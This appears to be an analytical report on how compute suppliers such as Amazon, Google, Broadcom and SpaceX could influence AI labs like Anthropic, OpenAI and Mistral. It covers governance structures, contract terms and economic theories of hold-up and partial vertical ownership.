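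The trustees' backgrounds may also affect how the trust behaves. Anthropic says they have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees at the time of the listing were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment five days before the S-1 came out. None of the four has made a career in AI safety, as Paul Christiano, a former trustee, had. This fits Mowshowitz's view that the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than a safety body. Its trustees may be good at spotting a conflict of interest with a supplier but less able to tell whether a model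 needs another month of testing.

### What Anthropic's directors must weigh

The directors the trust elects have the same legal duties as the other three. They don't represent the trust and cannot simply follow its instructions, although they know it can remove them. Because the company is a public benefit corporation, all seven must balance stockholders' returns against the public interest.

Amazon and Google benefit from this duty as stockholders. A director deciding whether to delay a model may consider how the delay would affect the value of their Anthropic shares, along with everyone else's. The duty does not cover the money they make by renting chips to Anthropic, because it concerns only what stockholders earn from their stock. In practice a delay could reduce both share value and chip revenue, and an outsider would struggle to tell which one a director had in mind.

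The law also allows only stockholders to sue to enforce the balance. A supplier with enough stock can try to sue the directors for pursuing the public purpose too far, but people whom an unsafe model might harm cannot sue them for neglecting it.

According to KSL, if the trust failed and the Class T share passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But they would owe their seats to a person with other aims, and the public benefit duty is loose enough to allow very different decisions.

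### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT and in which Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia own shares. It does so through a special class of stock called Class N. Anthropic uses the same name for its non-voting stock.

State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so before OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 it needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions that the two states obtained in return for not objecting.

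OpenAI's central promise to the California Attorney General (2025) was that the Foundation's board would have "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, along with the power to remove them. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, reports the same commitment and a requirement that the company keep the nonprofit's mission. The Foundation does not need to be the largest shareholder to have this power. It owned about a quarter of the company, slightly less than Microsoft did at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

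Both states describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them, so the terms don't rule out a right for other stockholders to remove directors. Even if Microsoft and other investors had that right, they could not choose the replacements, and the Foundation could appoint people with the same views. Removing directors could therefore put pressure on the Foundation, but it would be a poor way to take over the company.

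Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank therefore cannot appoint directors. They could still negotiate for a veto over certain decisions or for a board observer, because a sole power to appoint directors does not prevent either. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024.

The two labs differ most in what their directors may consider. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* quotes terms under which OpenAI Group's directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security matters and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must balance the mission and those interests in every decision. OpenAI's rule is stronger on paper because it excludes a supplier's returns from these decisions. Its effect depends heavily on what counts as a safety or security matter. Holding back a dangerous model clearly does, but signing a compute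 commitment so large that the company cannot afford to hold back a model looks like ordinary business, where the usual balancing applies.

The Foundation also has a safety and security committee that can stop a product's release. The two states receive advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance. Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside supervisor, so its terms depend more on what Anthropic's founders, staff and directors agree to.

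Critics doubt that the Foundation would use these powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The coalition Not For Private Gain still considered the reorganisation contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called the final terms a substantial improvement on the first proposal. The two judgements are compatible because Weissman was talking about the nonprofit's conduct and the coalition mostly about its rights.

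One reason for doubt is that the Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* (2025) reported that all the Foundation's directors would also sit on the company's board, to avoid fragmented governance. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board as an observer. When the other directors oversee the company for the Foundation, they are largely reviewing decisions they have already made as company directors.

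Directors can also have business ties to a supplier that did not appoint them. Adebayo Ogunlesi, one of the directors Neowin names, runs Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that joined with Microsoft in 2024 to finance data centres. A list of who appointed each director would not show this connection, though the connection doesn't mean that Ogunlesi has favoured Microsoft.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September, almost a year after the reorganisation, and noted that the company had not yet issued its first report under the new arrangement. The coalition had to suggest what the report should contain so that the public and the attorneys general could judge it.

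### ASML's seat at Mistral

ASML is the only equipment maker with a formal role in a lab's governance. When it invested in the French lab Mistral in September 2025, it received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, and its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, took the seat. ASML describes the seat as an advisory role in Mistral's future strategy and technology decisions.

ASML's stake of about 11% in Mistral came with a seat, while Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic did not, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to whether its owner gets one. ASML's seat presumably lets it hear about Mistral's plans early and argue about them.

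Mistral's articles of association determine how much further power ASML gets from its seat on the strategic committee. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French company form whose shareholders can design its governance almost as they like. In some such companies a strategic committee only gives advice, while in others it does much of the work of a board and must approve the budget or new share issues. ASML's description suggests that Mistral's committee only gives advice. French companies file their articles with a public register, so an assessor can check this.

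ASML sells nothing to Mistral directly, so it also has less reason than a cloud company to care how much compute Mistral buys. Bits&Chips' *ASML places €1.3B AI bet on Mistral* reports that the partners will explore using AI models in ASML's products, research and operations. On the committee, Dassen represents a shareholder that also wants to use Mistral's models, so he is more likely to press for features that suit ASML than for a faster release.

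### Formal independence and independence in practice

A board is formally independent of a supplier if the supplier can't appoint, remove or outvote its members. By that test, Anthropic's and OpenAI's boards are both independent of their suppliers. This doesn't settle whether they would decide against a supplier when doing so would have bad consequences, a question Stokel-Walker (2026) raises in *As Anthropic Goes Public* by asking who actually gets to say no. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the directors who dismissed him left the board soon after he returned.

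The best evidence of independence would be a decision that cost a lab or its supplier money, such as a release that the trust's directors delayed over the founders' objections. A long record without such a decision is hard to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's trust found nothing to object to, its directors settled their objections in private, or they are unwilling to object at all.

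Smaller signs are easier to find. One is how quickly the trust fills empty seats, and its record on this is poor. Another is whether the trustees disagree with the company in public. They have a regular place to do so in the commentary that closes Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year. Criticism of a particular decision there would count for much more than general approval. It would also help to know whether the trustees have their own lawyers and technical advisers, since trustees who depend on Anthropic's staff for information will mostly learn what the staff choose to tell them.

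For suppliers, the relevant evidence is their financial and professional ties to individual directors or trustees, and whether directors with such ties stay out of votes on compute contracts. Board minutes would show this, but companies seldom publish them. Some might come to light through Delaware's right to inspect company records, but only stockholders have that right, and Anthropic's largest outside stockholders are Amazon and Google.

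## What suppliers can withhold under their contracts

Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but a contract can give a supplier the right to refuse or delay something the lab needs. The supplier might be able to cut off chips, hold back money it has promised, charge more interest, or stop selling the lab's models to its customers. Each right comes from a specific clause, and most apply only in certain circumstances.

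Rijo found that Anthropic redacted numbers in its filed contracts, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amount of capacity tied to Amazon's. US securities rules let companies redact terms that they keep confidential and consider immaterial. Outsiders can therefore often tell what a supplier is allowed to do, but not how close Anthropic is to the conditions that would allow it.

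### Compute commitments

Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion by November 2026, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. The table combines the final amounts for Google and Amazon with the exit terms that *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) takes from the October filing.

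| Supplier | Commitment | Runs to | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Anthropic, if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | April 2036 | Anthropic, on the same terms |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | May 2033 | Anthropic, on the same terms; it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
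| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Either company, on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year. If the minimum for a given year were $11 billion and Anthropic used only $9 billion of capacity, it would still owe Amazon the other $2 billion, subject to some adjustments. Its minimum payment to Google averages about $16.5 billion a year and works the same way.

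These clauses don't let Amazon or Google withhold anything, but a lab that has already promised to pay for chips saves little money by training less. The clauses also discourage Anthropic from moving work between clouds, because it would have to pay the new supplier while still owing the old one its minimum.

SpaceX has the clearest right of any Anthropic supplier to cut the lab off, though it is not a known shareholder. It can stop supplying Anthropic for any reason or none on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic can also leave the contract. SpaceX owns a rival lab, xAI, and Anthropic expected to be paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month by December 2026.

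With smaller suppliers, Anthropic often has the stronger position. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, noted on the day of the listing that Anthropic could terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda because Lambda had missed a lease deadline. Another contract, worth up to $44.6 billion, depends on Nscale, also a cloud company, finding financing. In all, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions like these or carry termination rights that a party could already use.

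Cloud contracts usually also let the provider suspend a customer that doesn't pay or that breaks the provider's acceptable-use rules. Amazon relied on such rules in January 2021 when it stopped hosting the social network Parler. For a lab, these rules could matter more than the payment terms because they might cover what its models do.

### Money that depends on targets

Google agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion that Anthropic could request through December 2030. After the listing, $10 billion of this remained. Access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses a revenue target. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded these targets. Its compute agreements with other companies also include conditions.

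Anthropic can draw Amazon's remaining $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as it reaches computing capacity milestones under its commercial agreements with Amazon. According to an Amazon filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the November listing counts as one, Anthropic has until about May 2029.

AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. The $2.5 billion that AMD paid at the listing counts toward this promise, so, as Zinner explains, the first $2.5 billion of milestones will bring in no new money. AMD can now withhold only the remaining $2.5 billion.

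A revenue target and a capacity milestone give a lab different incentives. Anthropic could miss Google's target by holding back a product, but this wouldn't affect Amazon's milestones unless Anthropic also took less capacity. The supplier also partly controls whether a capacity milestone is met on time, because it could delay its own payment by delivering chips late.

Google's right to defer gives it more room for influence than an automatic rule would. If a missed target always stopped the money, Google could not offer to keep paying in return for a concession. Because Google can choose, it could excuse one missed target and enforce the next.

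When its remaining convertible notes fall due, Amazon can also collect the debt by paying less of what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. This right probably matters little, because at anything near the listing price, converting the notes would bring Amazon many times what it lent, and it can waive the ownership cap that limits conversion.

### Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI

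In February 2026 Amazon attached conditions to $35 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI. News reports described these as a stock market listing or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

Amazon's own filings confirm only the listing condition. According to the copy of the February filing at Boardroom Alpha, Amazon had to buy the remaining shares when OpenAI listed in the United States or met "specified milestones", whichever came first. The filing does not specify whether AGI is one of those milestones. The commitment would lapse if Amazon had not invested the money by the end of 2028.

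The conditions determined when Amazon had to pay, but it could buy any or all of the shares at any time "in its sole discretion", according to the same filing as reproduced by Equibles. The conditions therefore protected OpenAI as well as Amazon, since a listing would have forced Amazon to pay even if it had lost interest. Until the conditions were met, Amazon could choose whether to invest.

Amazon had invested its full $50 billion in OpenAI by the end of July. TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (2026), a report in Chinese on Amazon's quarterly filing, lists payments of $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion soon afterward. OpenAI had not listed by then, so either it had met a milestone or Amazon had chosen to pay anyway. Either way, Amazon can no longer withhold any of the last $35 billion. The payment also makes the lower end of the 23% to 24%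 estimate for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI more likely, because the round's full dilution now applies. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts Amazon's stake at roughly 5%.

### Broadcom's notes and the cost of default

Broadcom's contract has the harshest terms of any supplier contract Anthropic has published. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its chip rent by issuing notes, which carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a "Breach Period". Interest compounds quarterly, so after five years $10 billion of notes would grow to about $15.6 billion at 9% and $19 billion at 13%.

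KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, describes Anthropic's warning that some defaults on payment or performance could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately and also stop it from using Broadcom's loan to pay them. In April, Anthropic put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more.

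Lenders often overlook a small default if the borrower is a valuable customer, and Broadcom would have good reason to. But other companies may also have a say in that decision. On 26 October, Broadcom, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced that a new financing vehicle is raising $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The banks don't depend on Anthropic for chip orders, so they might be less forgiving than Broadcom. Broadcom can also name a financing partner for the notes.

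### What happens when a lab misses a target

Suppose Anthropic had held back its next model for six months from October 2026 because tests had found a dangerous ability. If its quarterly revenue had stayed at the third quarter's $17 billion instead of continuing to grow by $5.4 billion a quarter, it would have lost about $16 billion in sales over the six months.

The minimum payments to Amazon and Google for the same period would average about $13.8 billion. Anthropic would still use most of the computing capacity it paid for, to serve existing customers and test the new model. If a fifth of the capacity stood idle, the unused portion would cost Anthropic about $2.8 billion.

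Google's revenue target covers the previous twelve months, so the delay would take a while to affect whether Anthropic meets it. Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 was under $40 billion. If revenue then stopped growing, the total for the year to March 2027 would still be about $62 billion, because strong recent quarters would replace weak older ones. Anthropic would miss the target only if Google had assumed very fast growth when setting it, and the target is among the redacted figures.

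If Anthropic did miss it, Google could defer up to $10 billion. Anthropic could probably wait for that money or do without it. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales and would still have revenue of $17 billion a quarter, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the twelve months after September. The remaining money from Amazon and AMD would arrive late only if Anthropic also slowed its use of new chips.

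None of this would put Anthropic in default to Broadcom as long as it kept paying rent in cash or notes and met its other lease obligations. A default would be far more serious than a deferral, because Anthropic might then need Broadcom's agreement to avoid a bill of tens of billions of dollars.

The contracts would therefore add fairly little to the cost of a six-month delay, and lost sales would be a much stronger reason to release the model. This depends on Anthropic having so much cash. If it had spent the money from its listing by 2029 and its growth had slowed, missing the same target could leave it short of money for its minimum payments. Google could then ask for a lot in return for not deferring.

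### Sales through the clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned roughly 44% of its revenue through these marketplaces, compared with only 11% in 2023. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which implies that it fell to about 40% in the third quarter. Anthropic's dependence on the clouds for customers may therefore have peaked.

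Anthropic pays the cloud company a fee on these sales. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that the fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Marketplace sales were about $7.8 billion in that period, so if all the fees were on those sales, the cloud companies kept at least a third of that revenue.

A cloud company could put pressure on Anthropic by asking for a higher fee when their agreement came up for renewal, or by promoting its own or another lab's models more heavily. Anthropic has some protection because, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, it has its own contracts with customers who buy through the cloud company's marketplace, and it could ask them to buy directly. Some would hesitate, since large companies often commit to spending a certain amount with their cloud provider each year and can count marketplace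 purchases towards it.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude on their clouds, and none has an exclusive right to sell it. In OpenAI's early years, by contrast, Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. An exclusive supplier can do much more harm by refusing to supply, because the lab has agreed not to buy elsewhere.

Lease guarantees can also tie a lab to one supplier. Google has guaranteed Anthropic's leases on data centres in Kentucky, and Brinsa (2026) argues in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that such a guarantee can also give the guarantor rights to the capacity. If Anthropic could not pay the rent, Google might gain use of the buildings, which would help Google and the landlord more than Anthropic.

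The clouds already learn about Anthropic by hosting and reselling its models, and milestone financing probably tells them more, because a lab must show that it has met a target before it can collect. A supplier could use this information to time a price rise or to judge how badly the lab needs the money. The public sees much less. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships, only four of which were named in both. Akamai, for example, disclosed a contract worth about $11.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus does not attribute to it.

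### The theory of hold-up

Economists use the term "hold-up" for one party demanding better terms after another has come to depend on it by investing in their relationship. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the best-known account in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). Suppose a lab rents chips for $10 billion a year, and the cheapest replacement, including the cost of adapting its software, would be $13 billion. The supplier can demand up to $3 billion more a year before the lab would do better to leave. Klein, Crawford and Alchian called this kind of gap an appropriable quasi-rent.

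Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that companies protect themselves with long contracts or by merging. Their main example was General Motors, which in 1919 signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies, and bought 60% of it. They said Fisher exploited the contract anyway, and General Motors bought the rest in 1926. Ronald Coase later disputed this history and found no evidence that Fisher had exploited the contract. This doubt about the standard example is a reason for some caution in applying the theory to AI labs.

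Oliver Williamson stressed in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that a buyer may have many possible suppliers before it signs a contract and very few afterward. He also thought that parties could reassure each other by putting up something they would lose if the deal failed. A supplier's shares in a customer can work this way. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose value if Amazon did Anthropic serious harm, although Amazon might still gain overall.

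*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) argues that when a contract doesn't cover a situation, the owner of the assets involved decides. Amazon and Google own the data centres from which Anthropic rents, so they decide whatever the contracts leave open. This right doesn't come from their Anthropic shares, which carry a claim on profits but no control over Anthropic's assets, so Amazon would keep it even if it sold all its shares.

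### How well the theory fits Anthropic

Anthropic seems able to switch between kinds of chip more easily than one might expect. It manages its several kinds as "a single, fungible pool". A supplier could much more easily extract concessions from a lab that had written its software for only one kind of chip.

But Anthropic can only move work to chips that are available. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its total spending on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic reported that this cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its long-term contracts. Its compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in one quarter. The shortage also affected its customers. Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared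 with 37% for ChatGPT.

Replacing a large supplier under a long contract takes a year or more. When Anthropic announced a deal with Google and Broadcom in April 2026 for several gigawatts of new TPU capacity, it expected the first of that capacity in 2027. If a lab suddenly lost capacity, this delay would hurt it more than the difficulty of rewriting software. By this measure, SpaceX had the best opportunity for hold-up, since it could withdraw in 90 days.

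*AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic was returning rented chips and SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by more than a quarter. These events don't look much like hold-up. Parekh also expected US restrictions on Chinese companies to free up more chips in the United States. A supplier's power to hold up a lab depends on scarcity, which can ease within weeks.

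Amazon and Google are harder to judge because they cannot simply end their contracts, as SpaceX can, but still have some discretion under them. Anthropic warns that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon has already invested in one competitor, OpenAI. If Anthropic asked for more capacity than its contracts guarantee, Amazon and Google could deliver the extra slowly without breaking any promise.

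Anthropic has reduced this risk for part of its computing by keeping some leased chips in dedicated facilities, where it can decide how to use them without going through a cloud company. In Grossman and Hart's terms, this gives it some of the control that comes with ownership, although the landlord and lenders still have rights if it defaults.

### Suppliers that need the orders

A supplier can also be vulnerable to hold-up by a lab. SpaceX reported that one customer accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. At full delivery, Anthropic's payments would rise to about half of SpaceX's revenue, assuming the rest of its business stayed the same size. A supplier in this position has reason to hesitate before giving 90 days' notice, because it would need to find another customer for the chips.

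Broadcom depends on Anthropic in several ways. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts at the bank Mizuho expected Broadcom to earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. Broadcom projects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, so Anthropic could provide more than a third of that. Broadcom has also promised the banks in the $63 billion vehicle some protection if the chips are worth less than expected. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose a large customer, the money it had lent and part of the value of the chips.

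Other suppliers have taken on similar risks. Oracle has $638 billion of signed contracts it has not yet fulfilled, and AI contracts account for much of the recent increase, according to *Who Pays for the AI Buildout?* (Zinner, 2026). Oracle borrowed $46 billion in the financial year that ended in May, while its operations produced $32 billion in cash. A company that borrows to build data centres for a few labs needs those labs to keep paying.

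Amazon and Google depend much less on Anthropic's business than SpaceX and Broadcom do. Anthropic's contracts are worth less than 5% of either company's yearly revenue, so both could lose them without serious harm, while Anthropic could not easily replace either supplier. Amazon and Google depend on Anthropic mostly through their shares in it, which were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the listing. Mutual dependence therefore protects Anthropic well against SpaceX and Broadcom, but considerably less against Amazon and Google, its two largest outside shareholders.

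### Has a supplier used these rights?

Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It described the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It separately warned that Broadcom's roles as a chip supplier and a lender could affect Anthropic's access to computing.

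These warnings are weak evidence that anyone has pressured Anthropic. Companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over any they omit. The warnings are better evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought the contracts allowed such pressure.

Zinner similarly writes that the existence of a contractual right "does not show that a supplier has used" it. Anthropic says it has exceeded Google's revenue targets, so Google may never have had the chance to defer. Broadcom's notes exist mainly to pay rent on chips that start to arrive in 2027. Much of the suppliers' contractual power is therefore untested.

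A right can affect decisions even if nobody uses it. Anthropic's managers know which payments depend on revenue, and might avoid a delay without anyone at Google mentioning it. Outsiders would find this influence almost impossible to see. Open pressure might be easier to detect, because Anthropic is now a listed company and must disclose important changes to its main contracts. A supplier that waived a target or changed its prices soon after a disputed release would deserve a closer look.

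## What a supplier gains or loses when a lab slows down

A supplier with a contractual right to pressure a lab will probably use it only if it expects to gain. Economists study a version of this problem, which they call partial vertical ownership, where a company holds a minority stake in its own customer or supplier. Most of their work concerns prices and competition, not safety, but the same method applies here. An analyst can add up everything the shareholder earns from the relationship, then see how the total changes when the other company acts differently.

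### Profit without control

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) analyses a shareholder's claim on profits separately from its say in decisions. A say in decisions changes how the part-owned company behaves, while a claim on profits changes how the shareholder runs its own business, since it now gains when the part-owned company does well. The paper calls a claim on profits without any say a silent financial interest, and Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic formally fit that description.

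Hunold and Schlütter (2019), in *Vertical Financial Interest and Corporate Influence*, apply the same approach to supply chains. A supplier that owns a fraction α of its customer tries to maximise its own profit plus α times the customer's profit. The customer's managers weigh the interests of their shareholders, and β is the weight they give to the supplier. They therefore maximise

β × (supplier's profit + α × customer's profit) + (1 − β) × customer's profit.

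Collecting terms and dividing by the weight on the customer's profit shows that the managers act as if they cared about their own company's profit plus σ times the supplier's, where

σ = β / (1 − β(1 − α)).

If the supplier has 20% of the profits and 20% of the influence, σ is about 24%. The customer would then give up a dollar of its own profit if that brought the supplier more than about $4.20. If β is zero, σ is zero however large the stake.

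Anthropic's charter sets β close to zero for Amazon and Google, but a contract can give a supplier influence without votes. If Google's right to defer funding led Anthropic's managers to give Google's interests a weight of 5%, σ would be about 5.2%, and Anthropic would give up a dollar of profit only if Google gained at least $19. The formula also implies that a supplier with more shares but the same influence distorts the lab's decisions slightly less, because it cares more about the lab's profit.

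Nobody has measured β for an AI lab, and it is hard to measure anywhere. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019) lists how ownership turns into control as an unsettled question in research on investors that own parts of competing companies.

### Which side holds the shares

When a supplier and its customer each add a profit margin, the final price is higher than a single merged company would charge. Economists call this double marginalisation. *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation* (Hunold and Stahl, 2016) summarises a 1989 model by David Flath in which a supplier that holds non-controlling shares in its customer charges less, because a high price reduces the value of those shares.

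The effect is small for a stake the size of Amazon's. For example, if a supplier's cost is $20 a unit and its one customer can resell 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, a supplier without shares does best by charging $60, and the customer resells at $80. With 14.6% of the customer's profits, the supplier does best by charging about $57, and the final price falls to about $78.40. Each extra dollar that Amazon charged Anthropic would cost Amazon about 15 cents through its shares, leaving it 85 cents ahead.

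The results differ when the customer holds shares in the supplier. Patrick Greenlee and Alexander Raskovich found in 2006 that these shares do not change output or consumer prices if the supplier is a monopoly that charges all its customers the same price. The customer gets back part of what it pays as a shareholder, but the supplier raises its price by enough to offset this gain.

Hunold and Stahl reach a less comforting conclusion about suppliers that face competition. In their example, two retailers each pay a supplier $100 a unit, the same price as the next best source. One retailer buys a non-controlling 25% of the supplier. Since that retailer gets a quarter of its payments back, the supplier can charge it $133 and keep its business, and the retailer's real cost is still $100. But the retailer also earns a quarter of the supplier's profit on everything its rival buys. It now loses less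 when customers switch to the rival, so it raises its prices, and the rival follows. As real-world support, they cite a study in which wholesale electricity prices rose after a large Australian electricity retailer bought a stake in a power station.

OpenAI could end up in the retailer's position through its warrant for AMD shares. If it earned and bought all of them, it would own about 8.9% of AMD, which also sells chips to Anthropic. OpenAI's share of every $1 billion AMD made from Anthropic would then be about $89 million, which might make OpenAI very slightly less eager to take Anthropic's customers.

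These results also depend on how the customer pays. Flath assumed a fixed price per unit, whereas a compute commitment works more like a large fixed fee with free use up to the committed amount. Hunold and Schlütter found that when a supplier charges fixed fees and its customers could buy elsewhere, holding shares in them can raise consumer prices. Without shares in its customers, the supplier would keep its per-unit price low, which makes them compete harder and leaves any customer that refuses the contract worse off. Owning shares gives it a reason to protect their profits, so it charges more per unit. The reassuring result for supplier-held shares may not apply to AI compute, then.

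### Would a supplier cut off a lab's rivals?

Amazon could, in theory, help Anthropic by refusing to rent chips to OpenAI or by renting them on worse terms, a practice called foreclosure. It wouldn't need any votes at Anthropic to do this, because Amazon decides who rents its chips and on what terms.

*Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* (Levy, Spiegel and Gilo, 2018) explains why a supplier with a minority stake in a customer usually has little reason to refuse to supply that customer's rivals. The supplier bears the whole cost of the lost sales but shares the benefit with the customer's other shareholders. Suppose that refusing a rival would cost the supplier $100 million and raise the favoured customer's profit by $150 million. A supplier that owned the whole customer would gain $50 million. With a 14.6% stake, it would receive only about $22 million and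 lose $78 million overall. At that stake, refusing would be profitable only if the customer's gain were almost seven times the supplier's loss.

The incentive reverses when a customer controls its supplier through a partial stake. If the favoured customer owned 51% of the supplier and ordered it to refuse the rival, the customer would gain $150 million and bear only $51 million of the supplier's loss. The supplier's other shareholders would bear the rest. Spiegel also finds, in a separate model, that a customer's stake in its supplier increases the concern about foreclosure, while a supplier's stake in its customer reduces it.

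Levy and colleagues add that much depends on who else owns the customer. A supplier buying into a customer with many small shareholders has to pass most of the gain to them. Foreclosure can still be profitable if the supplier buys out a controlling owner with a very large holding, since few others are then left to share the benefit. Anthropic looks much more like the first case, because its founders control the vote but together own only about 13% of the shares.

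This reasoning assumes that the supplier gets no more than its share of the customer's profit. *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership* relaxes that assumption by allowing for tunnelling, in which a part-owner extracts more than its share of a company's profit, for example by overcharging it. If Amazon could raise the prices it charges Anthropic whenever Anthropic gained from OpenAI's difficulties, it would collect far more than 14.6% of the gain. The paper finds that the incentive to foreclose can then be stronger than, equal to or weaker than it would be under a full merger, depending on how well the law protects minority shareholders and limits such pricing. Anthropic's long contracts make overcharging difficult until they come up for renewal.

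The evidence on foreclosure is mixed. Levy and colleagues cite several studies showing that American cable companies tended to favour television networks they owned and exclude others. But they also describe David Reiffen's 1998 study of the railway Chicago and North Western, whose share price rose on news that Union Pacific was more likely to gain effective control through a partial stake. If investors had expected Union Pacific to make the smaller railway turn away other customers at its own expense, the price should have fallen.

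### Shareholdings between earlier business partners

Companies held shares in their customers and suppliers long before the AI boom. *Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships* (Allen and Phillips, 2000) studied 402 stakes of at least 5% that companies bought in other US companies between 1980 and 1991. In 150 cases, the two companies had a business relationship, most often joint research, marketing or a supply agreement.

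When a stake was announced, the target company's share price rose by an average of 9.1% more than market movements predicted if the two companies were business partners, and by 5.5% more if they weren't. Companies in research-heavy industries with such partnerships also had the clearest gains in operating cash flow, and investment rose. Investors' own share prices did not change significantly. The investing company got a board seat in 59% of cases, but Allen and Phillips found no separate benefit from the seat. This fits the idea that a stake helps by tying the two businesses together, with little need for formal control.

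AI labs differ from these companies in size. The typical business partner in the study had assets worth 1.3% of its investor's, while Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion at its listing. Allen and Phillips excluded stakes that lasted less than two years, so the results omit relationships that quickly went wrong. The sample also mixes customers that own suppliers with suppliers that own customers, which the theory treats very differently.

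*Corporate equity ownership, investment, and product market relationships* (Clayton and Jorgensen, 2011) offers an explanation for the rise in investment. In its model, a company gains by holding shares in the maker of a complementary product, one that people use together with its own, and both companies then invest more. Compute and AI models are complements, so by this theory supplier stakes should accompany heavier spending on compute and data centres. Spending has risen enormously, but rapid growth in demand for AI could explain that without the stakes.

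Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006), in *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, examined more than 10,000 customer–supplier pairs and found that relationships lasted significantly longer when the customer owned part of the supplier. The stakes may not have caused the difference, because customers may simply buy shares in suppliers they already expect to keep. Gonçalves (2023) notes that the study could detect only holdings of 5% or more; a study with that limit would miss Nvidia's 0.9% of Anthropic.

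In Fee, Hadlock and Thomas's study, customers held shares in their suppliers, so it is better evidence about OpenAI's AMD warrant than about Amazon's stake in Anthropic. None of these studies examined whether a shareholder persuaded a company to release a risky product sooner.

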